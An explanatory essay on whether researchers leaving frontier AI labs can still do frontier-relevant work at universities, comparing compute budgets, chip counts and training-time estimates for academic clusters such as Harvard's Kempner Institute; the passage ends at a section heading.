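# Can frontier AI researchers continue their work at a university? The compute gap and its limits

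## The question and the terms it needs

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their work takes an enormous amount of processing power, or "compute", and universities have far less of it. Can a researcher who moves from a frontier lab to a university still do work that matters to the most capable models, or does the move amount to leaving the field?

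Suppose, as an extreme case, that the US government moves frontier AI development into secret facilities staffed by people with security clearances. A researcher at one of the labs declines to join, perhaps because of unease about military uses or because the results would stay secret. The researcher still wants to work on AI and starts talking to universities. EDUCAUSE's *The Best AI Researcher in the World Isn't Coming to Your Campus* (2026), an article for university leaders, describes a conversation of this kind, in which a provost makes the case for the institution and the candidate nods politely, then asks about compute. Most institutions do not have a ready answer to that question.

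There is no public evidence of a US government programme that builds AI models, but there is a federal task force on AI. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal effort to keep the country ahead in AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It has 120 days to assess the technology and recommend a role for the government, write Wasinger and Yang (2026) in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, so its recommendations should arrive around the start of February 2027. Days before the announcement, the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI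 companies over regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The White House and AI firms have also been preparing secret safety measures together, according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

The idea of a national project has been in circulation for some years all the same. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, recalls that a congressional commission on China called in 2024 for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and that the energy secretary spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" a few months later. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) has a gentler version in view, in which failed companies become national laboratories under democratic control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*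 (2025) works through the scenario closest to the one here, where the government brings development into a single project under its direct control. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.)

The most detailed forecast is in "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure location. They would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". The government would not need to formally nationalize the labs. They might merge more or less voluntarily, and their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Researchers might then have to decide whether to stay with an employer that had joined the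 project, without ever receiving a job offer they could decline.

Most consequences of moving from a lab to a university have little to do with secrecy. People also leave labs because they distrust the company's direction, want to publish freely or would like to teach, and the computing power available to them on campus is the same whatever their reason. A classified project would add one complication, since a government that classified such work might also have powers over what universities could do.

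### What compute is and where it goes

Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Most chips used for training are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which perform many simple operations at once. A more practical unit is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU used for one hour. A figure in GPU-hours means little unless the type of GPU is given, because some types are several times faster than others.

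A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the developer runs a vast body of text through the model. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The software then compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is still a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with another question.

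Post-training shapes this raw model's behaviour and skills. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A rule of thumb gives the compute for pretraining:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model multiplies once and adds once for each parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Learning from that token costs about twice as much, another 4, because the procedure has to calculate two sets of corrections: one for the parameters themselves and one to pass back to the layer before. (Some models switch on only a fraction of their parameters for any given token. For these the rule counts only the active ones.)

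By this rule, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2×10¹⁰, or 1.2×10²⁰, FLOP. An Nvidia H800, a data-centre chip, has a peak speed of 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so one running at full speed would finish in about 34 hours. Chips never run at full speed for a whole training run, because they wait for data and for each other. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilization. For pretraining, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilization of roughly 15 to 35 percent and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. On those assumptions, the model takes between 96 and 225 H800-hours to train and costs between $145 and $675, which a modest grant would cover. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organization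 that tracks the inputs to AI development.

The final training run, which produces the released model, takes the smaller part of this money, so a researcher with no wish to build a flagship model cannot assume that most of the money is unnecessary. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6 percent of it went to the final runs of released models. They found similarly low shares at two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed the figures in stock-market filings: 22.6 percent of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3 percent of $216 million at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

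Experiments are expensive because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the surest way to find out is to train larger models. Epoch AI gives this as one reason most compute spending at the labs goes to experiments. Some of these experiments are called "derisking runs", and Epoch AI counts them separately from the final run they prepare for. A researcher who moves to a university therefore loses compute for experiments that they used every week, even if they never worked on a final run.

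The same figures can also be read more hopefully. If most of the cost lies in finding out what works, someone who already knows can skip much of it. Denain and Wu looked for this effect among companies that trail the leaders, which should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction and Z.ai does not, so the evidence is thin. Still, a researcher who has just left a lab can use some of that knowledge, within the limits of any confidentiality agreement.

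After training a model, a developer can keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet, or publish them. A model with published parameters is called an open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and modify it without paying for the pretraining. Examining its internals or training it further takes far fewer chips than making it did.

### What counts as frontier-relevant work

"Frontier-relevant" work can mean building leading models, inventing methods used in them, or studying and testing them. Compute plays a different role in each case, and leaving the field means something different too.

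Building models is the plainest sense of frontier-relevant work. The people at OpenAI who trained GPT-4.5 were doing it, and so were the engineers who kept the chips running. In this sense, researchers leave the field when they stop contributing to any model at or near the highest capability. Changing employers doesn't necessarily mean leaving, because universities and companies sometimes train models together. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) attributes about 20 percent of large-scale models since 2012 to such collaborations, but it defines "large-scale" as the top quarter by compute, a much wider group than the leading models of the day.

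Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a good example of a contribution to methods. In reinforcement learning, a developer needs a baseline for judging whether an attempt was better than expected, and a common way to get one was to train a second model alongside the first. GRPO removes the need for the second model by having the first answer the same question several times and comparing each answer's score with the group's average. DeepSeek used GRPO for its own reasoning models, and other developers adopted it. DeepSeek has far more chips than a professor does, so the example doesn't show whether a university could make such a contribution.

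A researcher has exited in the methods sense when nothing they produce would change how a leading developer trains its models. This is hard to observe because labs often keep their training methods secret, so outsiders may learn late or never that a lab has adopted a researcher's work. Citations are a weak substitute, since other academics can cite a method for years without any lab using it.

Researchers can study and test a model that someone else has trained. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model with open weights, which researchers could examine without pretraining it themselves. So many did that the work became known as "BERTology". Besiroglu and colleagues counted the papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, that investigated BERT or its close relatives or ran experiments on them. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, about 3 percent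 of the conference's papers.

A researcher exits in this third sense when they can no longer get access to models close enough to the leading ones for the findings to carry over. How close a model is depends partly on its age. A 2021 paper on BERT, for example, was about a model already three years old. Whether such a gap matters depends on the finding. A general fact about how such networks store grammar may last, while a measurement of one model's error rate goes out of date with the model.

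These tests do not measure whether a person has a career. A professor with a full laboratory and well-cited papers may have left the field by all three tests, while someone with a few rented GPUs and a downloaded model may have left it only by the first.

### Two positions

On one view, researchers without frontier compute can only watch others do frontier research. Chesterman (2026), a vice provost at the National University of Singapore, writes that the centre of AI research has moved decisively from universities to private laboratories, and that universities find it increasingly hard to interrogate, reproduce or contest the systems those laboratories make. Besiroglu and colleagues describe academics as sidelined from research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. They report that the academic share of large-scale models fell from around 65 percent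 in the early 2010s to about 10 percent a decade later. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, argues that the best researchers go where the compute is, because compute sets the scale and complexity of the experiments they can run. In its strong form, this position covers all three senses: academics cannot build a leading model, show that a method works at the scale where it would matter, or properly examine models that companies keep closed.

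On the other view, academics contribute ideas and understanding rather than compute. Epoch AI sketches a version of this argument for companies with little compute, which may be able to "out-think" the rich ones. Scarcity pushes them towards risky ideas that would save a great deal of compute if they worked. A frontier lab has reason to stay with familiar methods, because a risky idea that fails in a very large training run costs much more. By the same argument, a professor could pursue an idea no lab would bet on, and could spend years studying why a model behaves as it does when a company would move on to the next model.

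Someone who argues that ideas matter more than chips can concede, without much harm to their case, that universities cannot build leading models. The disagreement is about the other two kinds of work. For methods, the question is whether a lab can learn anything about a large model from a small experiment, and for study and testing, it is whether outsiders can get access to models worth studying.

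## Measuring the gap between universities and companies

The size of the compute gap depends on what one counts. In a 2022 survey, academic and industry researchers reported using about the same number of GPU-hours. In papers at a leading conference in 2021, companies had a compute advantage of about five to one. A single frontier lab spends more than a hundred times as much as one of the richest American computing departments, and a lab can own thousands of times as many chips as a university. These figures differ because they describe different groups of people and different machines, so a researcher thinking of leaving a lab needs to know which figure fits their own case.

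### Who trains the notable models

Early work on the gap compared research output by employer. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) did this for 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It treated 2012 as a natural experiment because a neural network trained on GPUs won the ImageNet image-recognition contest that year, and the method unexpectedly took over the field. The study used conferences in other areas of computer science, which the change hardly affected, to estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without it. Compared with that estimate, the largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference, the world's top 50 universities published 40 more, and universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer.

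The divide they found was between rich and poor institutions, with the best universities on the same side as the firms. Their evidence that compute caused this divide is weaker than their evidence that it happened, because the evidence about compute comes from the words used in the papers rather than from records of machines.

Besiroglu and colleagues instead counted models, starting from 650 "notable" machine-learning models. A model qualified if it had citations in the top tenth for AI publications of its period, historical importance or a state-of-the-art result. The academic share fell from around 65 percent to about 10 percent among the quarter of these models that used the most compute for their time. Industry-only teams have dominated this group since 2017 and built about 81 percent of its models in 2022.

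The imbalance was even greater among models that learn from data without human labels, as language models do. Of the 23 such models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. The largest from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but used less than 1 percent of the compute that went into the largest industry model.

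Cost explains only part of the decline in academics' share of models. That share can fall while the number of academic models stays the same, if companies train more. Academics also choose different problems, which Besiroglu and colleagues list among the causes of the divide, along with money, engineering staff and access to data centres. A small improvement on a well-explored task can be worth a lot to a company but offer little new science to a professor.

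Their analysis covered about 1.2 million publications in 25 subfields. Where words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became 10 percent more common in abstracts, the proportion of papers from academic-only teams fell by 1.73 percent, and in language modelling by 2.76 percent. This leaves the same doubt, because the pattern would appear whether academics could no longer afford a topic or had lost interest in it.

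By 2024, academia's remaining tenth had disappeared. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90 percent of that year's notable models and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. The earlier figure covered only the heaviest quarter of models, while this one covers notable models of every size, so the heaviest quarter had no academic models either. The other 10 percent or so of 2024's models presumably came from government bodies and from collaborations, which may well have included academics.

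The count is close to conclusive evidence that university teams working alone do not build leading models. It is almost no evidence about where methods come from, because if a company uses a training technique that a professor invented, the resulting model is counted as the company's.

### What hardware papers report

Many papers report which chips the researchers used, so universities and companies can be compared at closer to the level of a single project. Besiroglu and colleagues collected the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021 and calculated each set-up's peak speed. Teams with an industry author reported hardware about five times as powerful, on average, as teams without one. Around 30 percent of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics, while others had much the same equipment as academics.

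Five to one is a surprisingly small gap, partly because conference papers cover only the work that companies are willing to describe in public, which rarely includes the runs behind commercial products. The grouping also matters. A paper by a professor and one company researcher counted as industry, so some of the "industry" hardware belonged to projects that academics worked on.

A larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found no strong correlation between computing resources and research environment, meaning academia or industry, according to its abstract. At first this seems to mean that there is no gap. The study gathered 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 and used keywords to pick out 5,889 about foundation models. It used a language model to extract the GPU details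 and classed each paper as academic or industrial by its senior author's employer. An undated project page for the same study, *Chasing Compute*, has a firmer wording, in which computing "is not correlated with research environment". The page gives the same numbers of papers and surveyed authors, so new data do not seem to explain the different wording.

In the body of the 2025 paper, however, Hao and colleagues describe industry's dominance in the high range of computing speed and a growing resource gap between private and academic institutions. Both statements can be true because the largest papers used far more GPUs than the typical one. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, which both academia and industry can obtain, so their typical papers look alike. The mean was about 46, with a standard deviation of 933, so a very small number of papers must have used thousands, and the difference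 between academia and industry appears among these. "Not correlated" is therefore too strong, and a reader who saw only the project page would be misled about the largest projects, which matter most here.

The two versions also differ in what they link to computing. The 2025 abstract links more computing to more citations, while the summary on the project page links it to higher acceptance rates and no longer mentions citations. The evidence on acceptance is thin. Only one of the eight conferences, ICLR, releases its rejected papers, and although those papers used fewer GPUs on average, Hao and colleagues describe the distributions for accepted and rejected papers as very similar. The evidence on citations is somewhat stronger, at least when computing is measured by total speed and not just the number of GPUs.

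These figures rest on incomplete reporting. Only 16.5 percent of the papers gave the number of GPUs. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues had both the published number and the first author's own account. The author had used more GPUs than the paper disclosed in 46 percent of these cases and fewer in 15 percent. Some respondents explained that they had not counted GPUs used for experiments that did not make it into the paper.

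The best evidence of this type comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. Chen and colleagues multiplied the number of GPUs in each paper's largest set-up by the peak speed of that type of GPU. They could do this for 5,360 papers (38.5 percent), a much higher share than Hao and colleagues managed. Papers involving industry reported more powerful hardware, and the difference remained after Chen and colleagues allowed for year, conference and topic.

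They also found that the typical set-up is still modest. Median peak speed rose from about 91 trillion FLOP per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. A single H800, the chip in the previous section's training example, has a peak of 989 trillion, so the typical NLP paper of 2025 used the equivalent of one and a quarter H800s. Only about 12 percent of the papers that reported a GPU count used nine or more.

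That is nearly a 14-fold increase in five years. Over the same period, the compute used to train notable models would have grown about 4,000-fold, at the five-month doubling time that Allen and Taufer give. Chip speed and total training compute are different quantities, since a run can also last longer, but longer runs could not make up a factor of 300. The hardware used in published NLP research has improved much more slowly than compute at the frontier has grown.

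All three studies share the weakness that peak speed describes a machine but not how much it was used. A server with eight GPUs counts the same whether a student ran it for an afternoon or a group ran it for six months, although the second job uses several hundred times as much compute. Researchers who query a company's model over the internet may use a great deal of someone else's hardware and report none. Chen and colleagues warn that this makes recent trends especially hard to interpret.

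### What organizations spend and own

Spending is a better guide to the scale of unpublished work. The Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey collects figures on research spending from American departments that grant doctorates in computing. Allen and Taufer report that in the 2025 survey, a department at the 90th percentile of a group of 57 spent $45.5 million. That total covers salaries, students and machines across every branch of computing. Most departments spend far less. Allen and Taufer found that median computing research spending at universities in the top class for research activity was $6.1 million in states that qualify for a federal programme to build up research capacity, and $14.9 million in other states.

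Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, which is 110 times the entire research budget of the 90th-percentile department. The final training runs of released models accounted for roughly a tenth of that spending, equal to the budgets of 11 such departments. The two Chinese developers are closer to a university's scale. MiniMax spent about three times the department's budget on research and development compute, and Z.ai spent almost five times.

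The Chinese companies spent less on final runs alone than the department spends in total. The shares that Denain and Wu estimated imply about $32 million for MiniMax and $27 million for Z.ai. In theory, a top American computing department could pay for a year of final runs at either company if it stopped paying its staff, but it would then have nobody to carry them out. It would also lack the experiments that the companies used to decide what to run.

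Some of these estimates are firmer than others. The two Chinese companies disclosed their totals, but Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP of each released model, and matched the models to spending one quarter earlier. Where a company had not published enough detail, they estimated the FLOP. They estimate that one MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and leaving out the Hailuo family cuts MiniMax's share for final runs from 22.6 percent to about 12 percent. Z.ai's total also omits the machines it owns. These uncertainties are far too small to close a gap of 110 to one.

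The gap has grown since. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its October filing to sell shares to the public (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of that, more than $4.4 billion, went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. If the categories match, Anthropic spent more on research and development compute in those six months than in all of 2025.

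Epoch AI's Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent even more in the third quarter, nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly figure covers more than research, and its definition may be broader than the one behind the $8.9 billion. The table keeps the categories separate and converts each amount to a yearly rate before comparing it with the department.

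| Spender and period | What the money paid for | Amount | Multiple of the department's budget, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing department at the 90th percentile, one year | All research | $45.5 million | 1 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | R&D compute | $141 million | 3 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | R&D compute | $216 million | 5 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | R&D compute | about $5 billion | 110 |
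| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | R&D compute | over $4.4 billion | over 190 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | All compute and infrastructure | nearly $10 billion | nearly 880 |

Comparing a whole company with one department is not entirely fair, but combining departments doesn't close the gap. If each of the 57 departments in the Taulbee group spent $45.5 million a year, which most do not, the total would be about $2.6 billion. Anthropic spent more than that on research and development compute in half a year. A stronger objection is that university budgets leave out computing that professors get free, such as allocations on national machines, which can be worth more to an AI researcher than anything the department buys.

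University budgets are growing unevenly. The 90th-percentile department's spending rose 60 percent in the latest year, from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending in the bottom quarter barely changed. Median spending rose by about half over five years, without adjusting for inflation. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If these trends continue, even the best-funded departments will fall further behind each year, and a researcher who judges an offer by today's ratio will underestimate the gap they will soon face.

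Unlike some computing budgets, a count of chips doesn't include salaries. Analysts usually convert a mixed fleet into "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, based on the electric power capacity the company has disclosed for its data centres. Anthropic had significantly fewer at the end of 2025. The university figures are older. Stanford HAI notes that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s in the same week that Meta announced one of 350,000. OpenAI's fleet is more than 5,000 times as large as Princeton's purchase.

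That number exaggerates what one person gives up by moving. A company uses much of its computing power to serve customers, and many employees share the rest. If, conservatively, only a third of OpenAI's chips went to research and 10,000 people shared them equally, each would have more than 50 H100 equivalents. Stanford HAI describes one to eight GPUs as typical for academics who have any, and a 2024 survey cited by Allen and Taufer found that the usual number was about four. On these assumptions, the gap per person is roughly tenfold, perhaps a little more allowing for older chips on campus.

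But labs concentrate their chips on a few projects, and someone on such a project may direct thousands of GPUs for weeks. The average is a fair estimate for employees who run small experiments, but it understates the compute available to those who test ideas at large scale. How much people lose by leaving depends heavily on which of these jobs they had.

### Whether compute is what holds researchers back

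Research results can differ less than the resources behind them. Chen and colleagues compared the hardware used for papers with the citations and awards they received. Between 2020 and 2023, the 20 percent of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84 to 90 percent of reported computing capability. These papers received 27 to 32 percent of citations and 20 to 33 percent of awards. If hardware made no difference, they would have received about 20 percent of each.

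Papers with more hardware have a small citation advantage. Among the papers with the most hardware, 14.5 percent were in the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1 percent of the others. After allowing for year, conference, topic and team size, Chen and colleagues found that ten times the hardware went with a rise of 3.5 places on a 100-place citation scale. Adding hardware to their statistical model explained less than half a percent more of the variation between papers. Taken at face value, these results imply that a researcher in the middle of the field who moved to a machine a tenth as powerful would slip a few places.

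An economist might object to taking the measured gap at face value, because the sample includes only papers that people managed to write.

Researchers choose projects that fit their machines, so the conference record omits projects that needed 10,000 GPUs and never got them. Most of these papers used eight GPUs or fewer, so the comparison is largely between small set-ups and slightly larger ones, and it is little help in predicting the effect of a drop from thousands of chips to four. Citations mostly measure other authors' interest, and a lab can adopt a method without citing anyone. The result is good news for someone who wants a respected academic career in NLP, but it is much weaker evidence that the same person could still influence how leading models are trained.

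Another approach is to ask researchers what stops them. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues did this for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in *Resource Democratization* (2024). They listed about 31,000 people in the United States who had published at leading AI venues or worked in AI jobs in industry, and received 533 full or partial responses. Of those who completed the survey, 67 percent worked in academia and 29 percent in industry.

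Compute did not appear to be the main constraint. Ninety percent of respondents rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire people, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. They also reported abandoning projects for lack of data or available researchers more often than for lack of compute. Still, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they did not have enough compute.

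Gelles and colleagues also asked survey respondents about their most compute-intensive project of the past five years. They found no significant difference in GPU-hours between academics and industry researchers, but the industry researchers reported spending significantly more money. Academics may have used cheaper, slower GPUs, in which case each GPU-hour would provide less compute. Academics also more often use machines their university has already paid for, and some may report the cost as zero. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, so similar GPU-hours do not establish that the two groups used similar amounts of compute.

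The survey's date matters more than either problem. Gelles and colleagues sent out most of the questionnaires in June 2022, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, though the paper appeared in 2024. Hao and colleagues found that foundation models were the subject of 2 percent of accepted papers at leading conferences in 2022 and 35 percent in 2024. Many respondents who said they had enough compute were working on problems that needed little, and some have probably changed subject since.

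Respondents also expected compute to matter less in future. While 59 percent strongly agreed that it had driven progress over the previous decade, only 40 percent strongly agreed that it would do so over the next one. The labs' spending on compute has since risen steeply. Respondents may still be right about where progress comes from, since better algorithms may have contributed just as much, but frontier companies have not found that they need less compute.

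Even in 2022, compute was a pressing concern for one group, its heaviest users. The more GPU-hours respondents had used on their largest project, the more they worried that a shortage would limit their future contributions. Someone arriving from a frontier lab would start out in that group unless they also changed the kind of problem they worked on.

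## Calculating what one university researcher can train

The largest model a university researcher can train depends on how many GPUs one project can use, for how long, and how fast the chips are. A university may own hundreds of GPUs, but a single project may not be able to use all of them.

### What a typical academic has

The figure of about four GPUs per academic comes from a survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a paper from Brown University. In the April 2024 survey, 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions reported what hardware they could use for a single experiment. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some of the better equipped could use four for weeks, or eight to 16 for days. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that "academic hardware" meant one to eight GPUs, usually for days and sometimes for weeks.

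Few of these were the fastest chips of the day. Only 10 percent of respondents had access to H100s. The most common data-centre chip was the previous generation's A100, which is about a third as fast, and many people used cheaper desktop or workstation cards. One professor at a liberal arts college had only a desktop computer with four gaming GPUs. Few could rent GPUs instead, since 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. One respondent reported sometimes waiting two or three days for GPUs to come free, and another said that waits were much longer around deadlines.

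The survey's sample of fifty people was small and self-selected. Khandelwal and colleagues spread the survey by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and people who were short of compute may have been more likely to answer. About 60 percent of respondents were PhD students, who may know less than their supervisors about how much compute a lab could get if it asked.

There seems to be no newer survey that asks the same question, and Allen and Taufer were still relying on this one in November 2026. The closest is the 2025 survey by Hao and colleagues, which covered 229 first authors on papers about foundation models. Most of their projects used between one and eight GPUs, and one to four was the most common range. That survey recorded what people used, not what they had access to, and its respondents also volunteered, but the typical case is similar in both samples. The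 chips have improved. Chen and colleagues attribute the growth in hardware used for language-processing papers mainly to newer generations of GPU and to medium-sized groups of them.

### What four GPUs can train

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long such hardware would take to pretrain well-known models, mainly from Pythia, a family of open language models made for research. They timed a few training steps on random data, then multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original recipe, without training any model to the end. For each machine they tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques, such as splitting the model's data among the GPUs, and kept the fastest.

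By this method, four A100s could train the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model in 18 days and the 6.9-billion-parameter model in 170. Eight H100s, the best machine they considered academic, would take four and 32 days. A lab that wants to train the smaller model could spend about $130,000 on a machine with four H100s and finish in eight days, or about $4,000 on one with two second-hand gaming cards and wait more than 100 days, which is the choice the paper's title refers to.

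These times are too short to plan with. By the paper's count, training the smaller model takes 1.9×10²¹ FLOP. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so four of them would have to run at 98 percent utilization to finish in 18 days. Eight gaming cards would have to run at about 130 percent of their peak speed to finish in the reported 30 days, which is impossible. The operation count is probably sound, because the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives nearly the same number. The error is more likely in the timing of a few steps or in the extrapolation from them.

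A utilization of 40 percent is more realistic. The original Pythia run used 64 A100s for three days and achieved about 37 percent. At 40 percent, the four A100s would need about 44 days to train the smaller model, close to the 41 days that Khandelwal and colleagues estimated before they optimized anything. The larger model would take about 300 days, and the two gaming cards would need more than a year to train the smaller one.

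Their broader point still holds after the correction, because a patient academic group can pretrain a billion-parameter model. Such a model is far from the frontier, but researchers can use it for controlled experiments, changing one part of the training and keeping the rest the same. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text. People first credited its success to its training objective, but controlled experiments later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Newer training recipes need more compute, however. OLMo-1B, a later open model the same size as Pythia's, was trained on ten times as much text, so four A100s would need well over a year to reproduce it.

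### What Harvard's largest AI cluster can train

Few universities can offer researchers more computing power than Harvard. Its Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, began with a $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. The institute's cluster has 1,144 GPUs, including 424 H200s and 384 H100s, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). The other 336 are A100s and RTX cards, which are less suited to a large training run. The University of Texas at Austin set aside a similar number, more than 1,000 new GPUs, for its own faculty and students, according to its *UT eclipses 5000 GPUs to increase dominance in open source AI* (2025).

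Nobody at Harvard normally gets all 808 H100s and H200s. The Kempner Institute's *Cluster Usage Policies* limit each user to 16 GPUs at a time and each account, usually a professor's whole lab, to 96.

The compute that a group of chips delivers is:

FLOP = GPUs × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

The H100 and the H200 both have a peak of 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second for this kind of training (the H200 has more memory). If a lab used its full 96 GPUs for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, it would get 96 × 9.89×10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 7.8×10⁶, or about 3×10²³ FLOP. OpenAI used roughly that much to train GPT-3, which was released in 2020 and had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Data and methods have improved since, so a model trained with the same compute today would be considerably better, but still far behind the leading models.

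The table rearranges the formula to show how long different groups of chips would take to train larger models. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a reasonable stand-in for the frontier, though on the high side, since Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less compute.

| Chips | 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization | 10²⁵ FLOP at 20% | 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% | 10²⁶ FLOP at 20% |
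|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 A100s (typical academic) | 640 years | 1,300 years | 6,400 years | 13,000 years |
| 16 H100s or H200s (one Kempner user) | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
| 96 (one Kempner account) | 8 years | 17 years | 83 years | 167 years |
| 400 (large reservation) | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 808 (all the H100s and H200s) | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |

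The table includes a row for 400 chips because 96 is not an absolute limit. John (2026) reports in *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* that one large project can now reserve almost 400 H200s while others use the remaining GPUs. Over 90 days, those chips would provide about 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP, roughly four times GPT-3's training compute. That is remarkable for a university, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same chips 20 years.

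Finishing that run in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s, or 2 percent of the chips that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI has. A researcher at Kempner therefore cannot build a leading model, even with every suitable chip in the cluster and at a tenth of the assumed size. Compute is less of a limit for researchers who work on methods or study existing models, because much of that work needs 10²³ FLOP or less.

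The Kempner Institute's web page *Kempner AI Cluster* gives a peak of 1.8 exaFLOPS (1.8×10¹⁸ FLOP per second), while the formula uses a combined peak of about 0.8×10¹⁸ for the 808 main chips. The cluster's other GPUs account for only a small part of the difference. The advertised figure probably assumes "sparsity", a feature that doubles the chips' nominal speed by letting them skip some calculations. Ordinary training cannot normally use this feature.

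The Harvard Crimson reported in October 2026 that Harvard was considering spending roughly $25 million on more GPUs, enough for a cluster about the size of Kempner's. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, said the purchase could double Harvard's AI computing capacity, though the amount was not final. If the new cluster matched Kempner's and the two could work together, it would still take them five years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The purchase would improve access more than it would increase the size of the largest run, because the new GPUs would be open to the whole university.

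At present, a Harvard researcher without a Kempner affiliation has access to much less compute. Researchers who use the university's main cluster can run jobs on idle Kempner GPUs, but higher-priority jobs can interrupt theirs at any time, according to the Kempner Institute's *Access by FASRC Users*. Faculty elsewhere in the university can also apply to the institute for an Accelerator Award, which provides up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days. The maximum award comes to about 6.6×10²² FLOP, a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. *Kempner Institute Announces Newest Accelerator Award Recipients* (Lang, 2026) reports that only four projects won one in 2026. The terms of affiliation can therefore matter more than the size of the cluster to a researcher negotiating with a university like Harvard.

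### What the formula leaves out

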